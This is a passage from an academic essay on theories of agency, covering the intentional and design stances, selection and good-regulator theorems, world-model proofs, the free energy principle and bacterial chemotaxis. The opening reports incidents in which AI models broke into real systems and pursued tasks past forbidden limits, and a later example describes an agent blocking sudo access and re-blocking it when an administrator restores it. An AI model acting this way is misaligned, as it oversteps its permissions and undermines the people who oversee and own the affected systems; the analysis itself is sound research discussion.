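Critics object to describing these events in terms of what a model wanted. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, grants that "what is the model trying to do" can be a useful question, but he objects to treating the intentional stance as the only explanation worth having. Someone taking Dennett's design stance would ask other questions, such as what the developers were trying to get the model to do and where its "trying" came from. Developers don't control each output, but they set the range of possible outputs and decide what the model can act on. In Salvaggio's view, talk of rogue models shifts responsibility from the company to the machine.

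The incidents give him some support. People connected Mythos 5 to the internet and turned off its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Those models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online, so "The model decided to attack a company" is a misleading summary of what happened.

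But Salvaggio also rejects a strict design stance. A machine whose text runs programs has acted on the world, whether or not it intended to, and knowing what its designers meant it to do is little help in predicting when it will do something else. Nobody designed Mythos 5 to attack strangers. If we say that it pursues the task past the limits it has been given, we can at least predict that it will do the same on other tasks where a forbidden shortcut is available, and test that prediction. Attributing a goal to a system doesn't excuse its maker either, just as the owner of a dog that bites is responsible partly because of what the dog is inclined to do.

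AISI's researchers use both stances. They describe the model's reasoning as motivated, then suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. This suggestion is a design explanation of the kind Salvaggio asks for. They have only indirect evidence for it, because testing it would take detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model, which they did not have.

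## What a successful agent must contain

In 2021 John Wentworth proposed inferring what a system must contain from how well it does its job, which someone may know without knowing how it works. Evolution, markets and AI developers all select some agents and discard others. If every agent that does well in a broad class of environments has a certain structure, the survivors will have it too, whether or not anyone intended it. Wentworth called such a result a selection theorem.

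*Understanding Selection Theorems* describes an engineer comparing two hypothetical cleaning robots. Robot A prefers a polished floor until it has polished one, then prefers an unpolished floor, so it keeps applying and removing polish. If someone holds a picture of another room up to its camera, it behaves as though it were in that room. Robot B has a stable goal, and when shown the picture, it moves to get a better view. An engineer who keeps picking the better prototype will end up with robots that have consistent goals and some memory of their surroundings.

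Money-pump arguments fit this pattern, since they imply that selection will remove agents that waste resources. But they assume there is a resource to waste, and they concern only the agent's goals. Researchers have made more progress with theorems about what an agent must know about its environment, a line of work that began in cybernetics.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system that varies, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. For a heated room, these might be the weather, the heater and the room's temperature. They counted a regulator as successful if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured predictability using entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

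Suppose that in certain weather the regulator sometimes heats the room, giving 20°, and sometimes doesn't, giving 15°. It could make the temperature more predictable by favouring whichever of the two is already more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore chooses at random only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and it would do just as well if it always took one of them. So the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

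Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator has to build a model, and that a brain must model its surroundings to regulate them successfully and efficiently. Their theorem supports much less. As they acknowledged, it allows for regulators that are equally successful but needlessly complicated, and these need not be models. The theorem also counts a regulator as a model if its action is a function of the system's state. That function may give the same action for every state, so a regulator that ignores the system entirely can qualify. Finally, the theorem judges a regulator by how low it keeps the entropy of the outcome, and a low-entropy outcome can still be a bad one. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* describes a thermostat that always brings the room to 350°F and counts as "good" because the result is so predictable.

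The good regulator theorem has still been cited well over a thousand times. A comment on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the original paper because it does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. Alfred Harwood proved a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), but the regulator's aim is still low entropy. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the theorem and a related result from control theory both define "internal model" so loosely that systems that don't use one qualify.

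### Controllers that anticipate

That result is the internal model principle. For example, a platform on a ship can stay level in a regular swell by tilting against the ship's motion. Once the platform is perfectly level, its sensors detect no error, but it must keep tilting in time with the waves. The controller therefore has to generate the rhythm of the waves itself.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what the standard argument assumes:

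- The environment, here the sea, produces disturbances that neither the platform nor the controller can affect.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs without any input from the thing it controls.
- In this settled condition, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

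The controller's states then form a simplified copy of the environment's states. This is a better notion of a model than Conant and Ashby's because the copy changes in step with the environment. But many successful controllers break the third assumption. For example, a thermostat in a draughty room has to keep reacting to the temperature indefinitely. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify, and show that without it the controller still models the whole system, including itself.

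They also prove that any such model is equivalent to a set of beliefs that update consistently, in much the same sense as in Virgo's earlier work on interpreting machines as Bayesian reasoners. The equivalence is limited because the beliefs change with time, as the platform's "belief" about the next wave would, but never respond to new evidence.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general theorem. The observer first picks a set of good joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if some group of those states is closed, meaning that a system that starts in the group never leaves it. The observer then interprets each internal state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that group.

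For example, suppose a thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on if the latest reading is below 20° and off otherwise, and the good temperatures run from 19° to 25°. The pairs "on at 19°" and "off at 20°" form a closed group because each leads to the other. The observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19° when the heater is on and at 20° when it is off, and these beliefs always update correctly. A larger closed group pairs "on" with anything from 19° to 24° and "off" with anything from 20° to 25°. An observer who chose that group would credit the thermostat with vaguer beliefs.

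Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has an interpretation of this kind, without the special assumptions of the earlier results. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so has a single, unchanging belief that the world is in one of the states in the closed group. At the other extreme, a detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on a long series of clues. We therefore learn little about a system from the fact that it has a model in this sense until someone can also measure how far its attributed beliefs vary with its internal state, and no such measure exists yet.

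### Reading a world model from a policy

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could act intelligently by reacting to it directly. Many successful AI systems have been built without an explicit world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that a sufficiently general agent must have learned one anyway. The agent's model has to match the real environment, unlike the beliefs attributed to a system in Virgo's account.

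The proofs assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. The agent's policy takes a goal as an input, so the same agent can pursue whatever goal someone gives it.

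The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences and call the number of sub-goals in a sequence its depth. They also allow either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, looking for the engineer may be the better choice.

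A bounded goal-conditioned agent has a maximum depth *n* and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to that depth, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success under the best possible policy)

If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The definition requires only competence, not consistent preferences or anything that looks like planning.

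The proof relies on giving the agent what amounts to a bet. Take the mouse on the icy floor, which lands on the right-hand square with probability 0.75 when it chooses right. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the mouse a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can first move right and then land on the right-hand square at most seven times in ten attempts, or first move left and then land there more than seven times. For each attempt, the mouse has to return to the middle and choose right. It can't control how often it slips, so it does best by committing to the likelier result, and its first move shows the experimenter which one that is.

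The chance of at most seven successes is 47%, so an optimal mouse bets on more than seven and starts by going left. If the experimenter changes the number to eight, the chance of at most eight is 76%, so the mouse starts by going right. Because its choice flips at eight, the experimenter estimates the probability as (8 − 0.5)/10, or 0.75. The experimenter needs to see only the first move, so the mouse doesn't have to make the ten attempts. Doing the same for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment.

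A mouse with a failure rate of 0.1 may flip slightly too early. When the number is seven, the worse bet is 90.3% as likely to succeed as the better one, which is just good enough, so the choice might flip at seven and give an estimate of 0.65. When the number is six, the worse bet is less than a third as likely to succeed, so the mouse has to get it right. Using more attempts improves the estimate, because the proportion of successes then varies less by chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never more than

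√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy reveals the probability to within about 0.022 at the greater depth.

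The result is weaker for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each attempt, it will most likely not happen at all in 50 attempts, so even an optimal agent's bets give an estimate of zero. An agent can therefore meet the definition at that depth without knowing about a rare disaster.

### Experiments and short-sighted agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then recovered a model from the agents' policies alone. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

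| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on at least some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance is enough in practice. Most of the error in the bottom row probably comes from what the agents themselves had failed to learn. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. Any estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

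However, the experiment is a limited test of the main claim because all these agents learned an explicit model and used it to plan, so the method recovered a model that the researchers already knew was there. Applying the method to a large agent that nobody had given a model would be more informative, but the agent would need to be able to follow these peculiar goals.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the result of its next action, nobody can work out anything about the transition probabilities from its policy, even if the policy is optimal. To act well, the agent needs to know only which action is best. If a mouse with one move to make chooses right, then going right is at least as likely to reach the cheese as going left, but both chances could be 90%, or both could be 1%. An agent needs to know the probabilities only when it has to compare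 courses of action that take several steps.

### Causes, randomness and memory

Richens and his colleague Tom Everitt had proved a companion result in 2024, about agents that cope with changes to their environment instead of new goals. An agent that adapts to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, which contains more information than transition probabilities. Suppose that a switch and a lamp always change in the same step. The transition probabilities show that they change together but not which one controls the other. An agent with new goals in the same room can plan well with the probabilities alone. But if someone may jam the switch or remove the bulb, the agent has to know which one controls the other.

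Both results depend on strong assumptions, and two papers from 2026 relax some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers agents that sometimes act at random, which can hedge between two bets instead of working out which is better. It also shows that competence at goals with only two sub-goals is enough. The paper leaves open what happens when goals concern only what the agent observes. If every state looked the same, nothing the agent did would affect whether it achieved such a goal, so we could learn nothing from its policy about how the states change.

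Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to perform well only on average and lets it see only part of the state. He asks the agent to bet on whether a particular observation will follow a series of actions. If the observation has a probability of 0.9, always betting against it loses 89% of the achievable success rate. If the probability is 0.51, always betting against it loses only about 4%. An agent with a low average loss must therefore usually identify the likelier outcome when the odds are clearly uneven, but not when they are nearly even.

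The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but a door lies ahead with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both must bet the same way in both, so it loses at least 44% of the achievable success rate on average. An agent that loses less than this must remember something about how it reached the corridor.

These bets reveal only which side of 50% a probability lies on. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities and still call for the same bets. To recover the probabilities, he gives the agent a choice between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance until the agent switches. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities in much the same way.

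Other kinds of task select for other structures. If the right bet depends on which of several hidden conditions currently holds, the agent's memory has to keep track of the condition. Nayebi compares the role of this lasting internal variable to that of emotions in guiding behaviour, but doesn't suggest that the agent feels anything. He also proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tasks must have equivalent memories if neither remembers more than the tasks require. Large neural networks probably remember much more than they need, so this result may have little relevance to real systems.

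A weakness of all these proofs is that their tasks are more or less direct questions about probabilities, so it isn't very surprising that an agent has to know the probabilities to do well. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also suffice, but nobody has shown that the work people give AI agents forms such a set. For example, an agent could be very good at fixing software without being able to arrange for an event to happen at most seven times in ten.

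### Recoverable information and actual goals

Even where the theorems apply, they don't show how the agent stores and uses what it knows. A reader could reconstruct much of a country's road map from a book listing the quickest route between every pair of towns, although the book contains no map. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent keeps that information in a separate component or consults a world model when planning. Nor does the grid map that probes decoded from GPT-OSS-20B show that the model stores such a map separately or uses it to plan.

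The theorems also don't show what an agent wants. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, inferring the world model from a policy and a goal. Knowing the goal helps greatly, because behaviour alone usually fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. With the goal known, the same bets will reveal even an agent's mistaken beliefs, provided it acts almost optimally according to them.

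But this requires the agent to adopt the goal it is given. When the mouse starts by going right, the experimenter concludes that it expects few successes. A mouse that simply likes going right would make the same move, and the experimenter would draw a false conclusion about the ice. The theorem's main assumption may therefore fail for any system whose real goal differs from the assigned one. An accurate world model also wouldn't show that a system's goals are good, since an agent that wants to protect a server and one that wants to destroy it can both use the same knowledge of how it works.

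### Behaviour without structure

Wentworth's programme aims at something more ambitious than world models. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Such an architecture might consist of a world model, a goal and a process that searches for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. *Agent structure problem*, a short reference entry, describes the cautious conjecture that a system behaving like an agent *probably* has the structure of one, and says that nobody has made this conjecture precise.

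The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists the action a perfect planner would take for every goal and every possible history. A machine that follows the table behaves exactly as the planner would, but it never searches for a plan and has no separate world model. Richens and colleagues' method uses only the machine's choices, so it would still recover an accurate model of the environment from the table. Their theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish the table from the planner.

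No one could build such a table for a long task. If an agent receives one of ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 possible sequences of observations after 100 steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that a program containing a large enough table is longer than a program that computes the same answers, and that compressing the table doesn't stop it from growing. A theorem could exclude lookup tables by limiting the length of the program.

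That would still leave some systems that don't plan. AlphaGo's move-choosing network is tiny compared with a table of all go positions, but it doesn't search for a plan either. Even if something agent-like must have produced the network or filled in the table, as designers produced the thermostat, that planning happened before the system was finished, so it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what the finished system contains.

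The discussion of Wentworth's 2022 post *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* includes other candidate counterexamples, such as a virus that can steer a whole population towards coughing without representing that result or reasoning about how to bring it about. But a single counterexample might only show that the definition of agent-like behaviour was poor. According to one comment, a disproof would have to show that nothing basically like the claim is true.

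Definitions are still the main obstacle. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) asks under which conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and whether those conditions would arise naturally. Altair avoids calling this implication a conjecture because it is not yet a mathematical statement that is either true or false. A later paper, *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, gives a partial result. It treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and proves that all policies meeting certain standards of robust behaviour share a structural feature. The paper presents the proof as a step towards solving the agent structure problem, since it infers something definite about a policy's structure from its behaviour alone. However, the feature is not yet a goal, a world model or a search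 for plans.

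## Accounts of agency that start from physics

Selection theorems start with a system that succeeds at some task. Other researchers start with matter moving according to physical laws and look for goals and beliefs in the pattern of its motion. If this worked, researchers would not have to specify a goal or decide in advance which variables are actions.

### Systems that settle on a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that makes the changes and the thing it changes. One of his examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders take longer but still finish the house. Billiard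 balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a push.

A ball in a bowl qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the sides, and a nudge only delays it. A thermostat also qualifies if the system includes the heater and the room, because the room ends up near the set temperature from a wide range of starting temperatures and returns there after someone briefly opens a window. A tree qualifies too, because it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling and may sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

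Flint compares such systems in three ways. Robustness is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. A barrier in the bowl would stop the ball, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. A tree can survive far worse damage than the thermostat. Duality is how clearly the part that optimises can be separated from what it acts on. The thermostat and heater are separate from the air they warm, but a tree has no such division, since its DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Turning a dial does this for the thermostat, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells.

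The ball in the bowl is hardly different from the rock that rolls downhill, which most people would not call an agent. Flint treats the ball as a weak case on a continuous scale and says that only some optimising systems are goal-directed agents, but he doesn't say what sets them apart. Runaway global warming might also count as an optimising system if many starting climates led to a narrow range of hot ones, although nothing in it learns about its surroundings or looks for another route.

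It is also unclear what makes a target set small. In classical mechanics, a large set of microscopic states of a closed system never evolves into a smaller one. A ball rolling in a bowl stops because friction transfers its energy to the bowl's atoms, and their final state depends on where the ball started. The target set is small only for an observer who records the ball's position and ignores the atoms. The research group Dovetail still lists a formal definition of optimisation among its core problems, and notes in *Defining optimization* that even a good definition might not let anyone check whether a real system meets it.

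Flint excludes anything that merely stays as it is, such as a rock on a beach, because its target set is no smaller than its starting set. The best-known physical theory of agency includes such things.

### The free energy principle

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, whereas many biological theories are about what things must do in order to exist. They describe the world as a set of quantities that change partly by rule and partly at random. They consider systems that have reached a steady state, in which the quantities keep changing but the probability of finding the system in any given condition stays the same.

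They then sort the quantities into four groups. For a single cell, these might be:

- internal states, such as the chemistry inside the cell;
- sensory states, such as the condition of the cell's surface;
- active states, such as the protein filaments that move the cell;
- external states, meaning everything else.

In the simplest version, external states directly affect neither internal nor active states, and internal states directly affect neither external nor sensory states. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent of each other once an observer knows the blanket's state:

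p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

The inside still carries information about the outside for an observer who doesn't know the blanket's state. Suppose that when sugar occupies most of a bacterium's receptors, the water is rich in sugar with probability 0.9 and the most likely level of some internal chemical is 2. When most receptors are empty, the probability is 0.2 and the most likely level is 7. The observer can then say that level 2 encodes the belief that the water is 90% likely to be rich in sugar, and level 7 the belief that it is 20% likely. These are as-if beliefs, like those that Virgo and colleagues attribute to machines.

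The surprisal of a state is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A state that the system is in half the time has a surprisal of 0.69, and one that it is in 1% of the time has a surprisal of 4.6. Variational free energy, a quantity from statistics and not the free energy of thermodynamics, is

F = surprisal of the system's own states + D

The system's own states are the internal and blanket states. D measures how far the encoded belief is from the correct probabilities for the external states. Friston and colleagues define the encoded belief as the correct one, so D is zero and F equals the surprisal.

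The last step is to show that internal and active states tend to change in the direction that reduces F, apart from noise and a circulating motion that leaves F unchanged. Friston and colleagues describe the change in internal states as perception and the change in active states as action. Perception adjusts the bacterium's chemistry to match what its receptors register, while action moves the bacterium, which changes what they register.

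In this theory, preferring a state means being in it often. Friston and colleagues equate lower surprisal with higher value, which makes the logarithm of a state's probability its utility. This works quite well for body temperature. A healthy person is nearly always close to 37°C, so other temperatures have high surprisal, and shivering and sweating look like ways of getting back to 37°C. It works less well for a system that often fails. If a mouse finds the cheese on only one run in five, going without cheese is the likelier outcome, so by this standard the mouse prefers it. A modeller can avoid this by writing the mouse's preferences into the model, but then the goal no longer comes from the physics.

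Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle almost tautological. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which helps to calculate a ball's path but not to learn how to throw one. In their view, a researcher makes a testable claim only by committing to a specific model of a specific system. They also point out that if one swapped the labels "internal" and "external", the same description would apply to a bacterium's surroundings, which would then hold beliefs about the bacterium. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which side of the Markov blanket is the agent.

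### Problems in the derivation

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that different papers on the principle have defined a Markov blanket in two ways that are not equivalent. One definition concerns which states directly affect which others, and the other concerns statistical independence. For each definition, they give examples that meet it but not the other.

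Two systems that don't affect each other directly can still be dependent, even given the current state of whatever connects them. For example, if two prisoners communicate only through a guard, knowing what the guard is doing now doesn't make the prisoners independent, because both remember messages the guard carried yesterday.

Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to the original proof's central lemma, which states that the motion of internal and active states can always be rewritten as a reduction in free energy. The lemma becomes trivially true if the encoded belief may depend on the blanket as well as the internal states, because one can then define the belief as the correct answer. A later version of the theory adds an assumption that rules out certain circulating motions. Combined with the first definition of a blanket, this assumption prevents sensory states from directly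 affecting internal ones, so a bacterium's receptors could influence its chemistry only through its active states. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the argument can be repaired. Their criticisms don't affect models that assume an agent that minimises free energy instead of trying to derive one from physics.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the assumptions on about the simplest systems that could satisfy them, in which parts influence one another weakly and in proportion to their states. These systems had both blankets and the required restrictions on circulating motion only for a very narrow range of parameters. Influences between neighbouring groups of states had to be symmetric, so the bacterium's receptors would have to affect the sugar as strongly as the sugar affects them. Living things depend on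 such influences being asymmetric.

Their most serious objection is that the theory describes how a system changes on average over all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state, but what the system does next also depends on how it reached that state. For example, a commuter on a platform is on her way to work half the time and on her way home the other half. Her average movement is zero, even though she travels each time. Aguilera and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution. Even if a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, this does little to predict what one animal will do next.

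Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most likely state changes, but argue that the critics misinterpreted the relation between surprisal and free energy. Friston's 2022 paper also offers a version that uses whole histories instead of momentary states. In the prison example, the prisoners are independent given how each started out and every message the guard has ever carried, provided that the random influences on them are independent too. This deals with the problem of memory, but it makes blankets easy to find, since any interface that carries all the influence between two things counts as one.

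Defenders of the principle welcome this generality. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare in small systems but present in essentially all physical systems that are large enough. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows, although these are soft blankets, which let some influence through. Even a candle flame may have a soft blanket, though its boundary shifts and its material is constantly replaced. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) adds to the criticism using two standard models, but it examines only the traditional version, which requires independence between momentary states. Some of the objections therefore don't apply to the newer versions, but if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one is not evidence of agency.

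### Blankets as tools and as boundaries

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a way to simplify calculations. In a network of related variables, the blanket of one variable is the set of others whose values, once known, make all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. A blanket is defined within a particular model, and adding a variable to the model can change it.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that work on the free energy principle treats the Markov blanket, a modelling tool, as if it were a real boundary, like a cell membrane. They call the tool a Pearl blanket and the supposed boundary a Friston blanket. *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply, summarises the charge as saying that people have wrongly transferred the credibility of Pearl blankets to Friston blankets. It argues that both are Markov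 blankets in different mathematical settings, and that one can use the principle as a modelling tool without claiming that blankets are real boundaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two uses.

Treating the Markov blanket as a modelling tool is reasonable, but then finding one shows only that a certain description works, not that the system has an inside of its own. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) develops the idea to sort objects into types by how their blankets behave over time. By this standard, a mechanical thermostat and an electronic one could be the same type of object. An object's type is relative to its environment, so two objects that behave alike in one environment may belong to different types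 in another.

### Information that keeps a system going

A rock and a bird both have a Markov blanket, but only the bird depends on what it knows to survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure this difference by how much worse a system survives when its state no longer matches its surroundings. Suppose many birds have hidden food, each in a different forest, and remember where. If someone shuffles the birds among the forests, their memories will no longer match their surroundings, and more of them will die over the next year. Rocks shuffled among fields will crumble no faster. Shuffled hurricanes will also last about as long, provided each still has warm ocean beneath it and cool air above.

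Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a system's viability as the negative of its entropy, so viability is high when the system is reliably in one of a few possible states. The value of the system's information is the viability it loses when all of that information is scrambled. Its semantic information is the least information it can keep, when the rest is scrambled, without losing any viability.

In their simulation, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five locations, knows which one contains food, and eats when it comes within one step of it. With five equally likely locations, it has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. It can eat food at the middle three locations without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or nearby, which takes 1.37 bits. Scrambling all of its information lowers its viability by 22.1 bits. In a variant where the agent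 moves away from food, its information has negative value because it harms the agent.

Unlike the free energy principle, this measure distinguishes a system from its surroundings. A bacterium needs information about the liquid it swims in, but not vice versa. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is more of an autonomous agent the more semantic information it has. They also suggest finding agents automatically, by searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximise the measure, but leave this for future work.

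Entropy is a rough proxy for survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in any of the states that allow it to maintain itself. A bird frozen solid, for example, may have very low entropy. One could instead use the probability that the system is in one of its self-maintaining states, but nobody can list those states even for a common bacterium.

A more basic problem is that agents can pursue goals that don't help them survive. A honeybee that stings an intruder may die from it. A language-model agent blocking sudo access needs to know a lot about the server, but scrambling that knowledge would usually ruin its work without threatening its existence, so by this measure it would have almost no semantic information. Neither would a thermostat, since swapping thermostats between houses doesn't make them break any sooner. The measure shows how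 much a system's survival depends on its knowledge, which is only part of what people mean by agency.

### Separating agents from other things that last

A theory that covers everything can help distinguish agents from other systems, just as Newton's laws cover both falling stones and powered aircraft without implying that they are alike. But the distinction has to be based on a property that varies between systems, and physical accounts differ on which property to use.

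In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) define an agent as a system that models its surroundings, meaning that it organises information about them and uses the result in later interactions. More complex models make more complex agents, from those that only sort their inputs to those that simulate possible futures. The threshold is very low, since even four electrons might qualify. An atom might qualify if it is described as a collection of particles, but not if it is described as a single thing.

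Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, set a much higher standard for agency. An agent must compress its microscopic details into a few larger-scale variables, and those variables must then constrain what its parts do. For example, the concentration of a signalling molecule in a bacterium summarises a great deal of chemistry and controls the motors that turn its flagella. The organisation must also come from the system's own activity, not from an outside designer.

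| System | Compresses its own details | Larger-scale variables constrain the parts | Organisation is its own | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed mechanically | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximal |

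These verdicts match most people's intuitions, but the one on language models depends entirely on the last condition, which concerns where a system's organisation came from. Horibe and Suzuki argue that training fits a language model to an objective chosen by someone else, whereas a bacterium's organisation serves to keep the bacterium going. For example, one bacterium turns down its respiration genes when it gets warmer, because warmth usually means that oxygen is about to run out. When experimenters reversed this link between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria soon evolved a weaker response. However, evolution changed the response over generations, much as training changes a network's weights. Two systems that now work identically could receive different verdicts because of their histories, so the account no longer defines agency by a system's dynamics alone.

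The language-model agent on the server rates very differently depending on the standard. It fails Horibe and Suzuki's test and has little semantic information, but together with the server it could score highly on two of Flint's scales. If someone restores sudo access while the agent is working, the agent may block it again, and changing a few words in the prompt would give the agent a different target. An administrator can predict more about what will happen to the server from those two properties than from the agent's origins or its prospects of survival.

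## Purposes in living things and in machines

Many philosophers of biology would object to comparing a bacterium with a language-model agent by behaviour alone. The bacterium has to feed itself or die, and nobody decided what it should look for, whereas the agent's task comes from a user. Whether a general theory must account for these differences depends on what makes the bacterium's swimming purposive. Biologists know enough about how it swims to make that question precise.

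### How a bacterium finds sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long. It is too short to compare the sugar at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current sugar level with the level in the recent past. It swims by turning several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward for about a second. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second.

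Receptors on the cell's surface control how often it tumbles. An empty receptor stimulates an enzyme that activates a signalling protein, and this protein makes the flagella turn clockwise. When sugar binds to the receptor, the enzyme becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. Over the next few seconds, other enzymes modify the receptors until the cell is tumbling at its usual rate again, even though the sugar is still there. These modifications lag behind the sugar level and so work as a short memory, making the rate of tumbling depend on how that level has changed over the last few seconds.

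Suppose that runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds on average, runs down it last 1 second, and the cell swims at 20 micrometres a second. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. The cell moves a net 10 micrometres toward the sugar in 2.5 seconds without ever detecting which direction the sugar is in.

Experimenters can trigger this mechanism without a gradient. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly moved bacteria from a weak solution of a chemical that attracts them into a stronger one. The new solution was the same strength everywhere, but the bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as if they were going up a gradient. Julius Adler had shown in the 1960s that bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can't use as food.

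This description doesn't mention a purpose. A theory of agency has to explain what we would add by saying that the bacterium is trying to reach food.

### Acting in order to go on existing

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system itself maintains the difference between it and its surroundings, so the boundary isn't just one that an observer has drawn.
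- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its actions. Water and cell push on each other all the time, but a swimming cell spends its own energy to change where it is, and a drifting cell doesn't.
- Normativity: the system's actions can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A muscle spasm starts inside the body, but it doesn't succeed or fail at anything.

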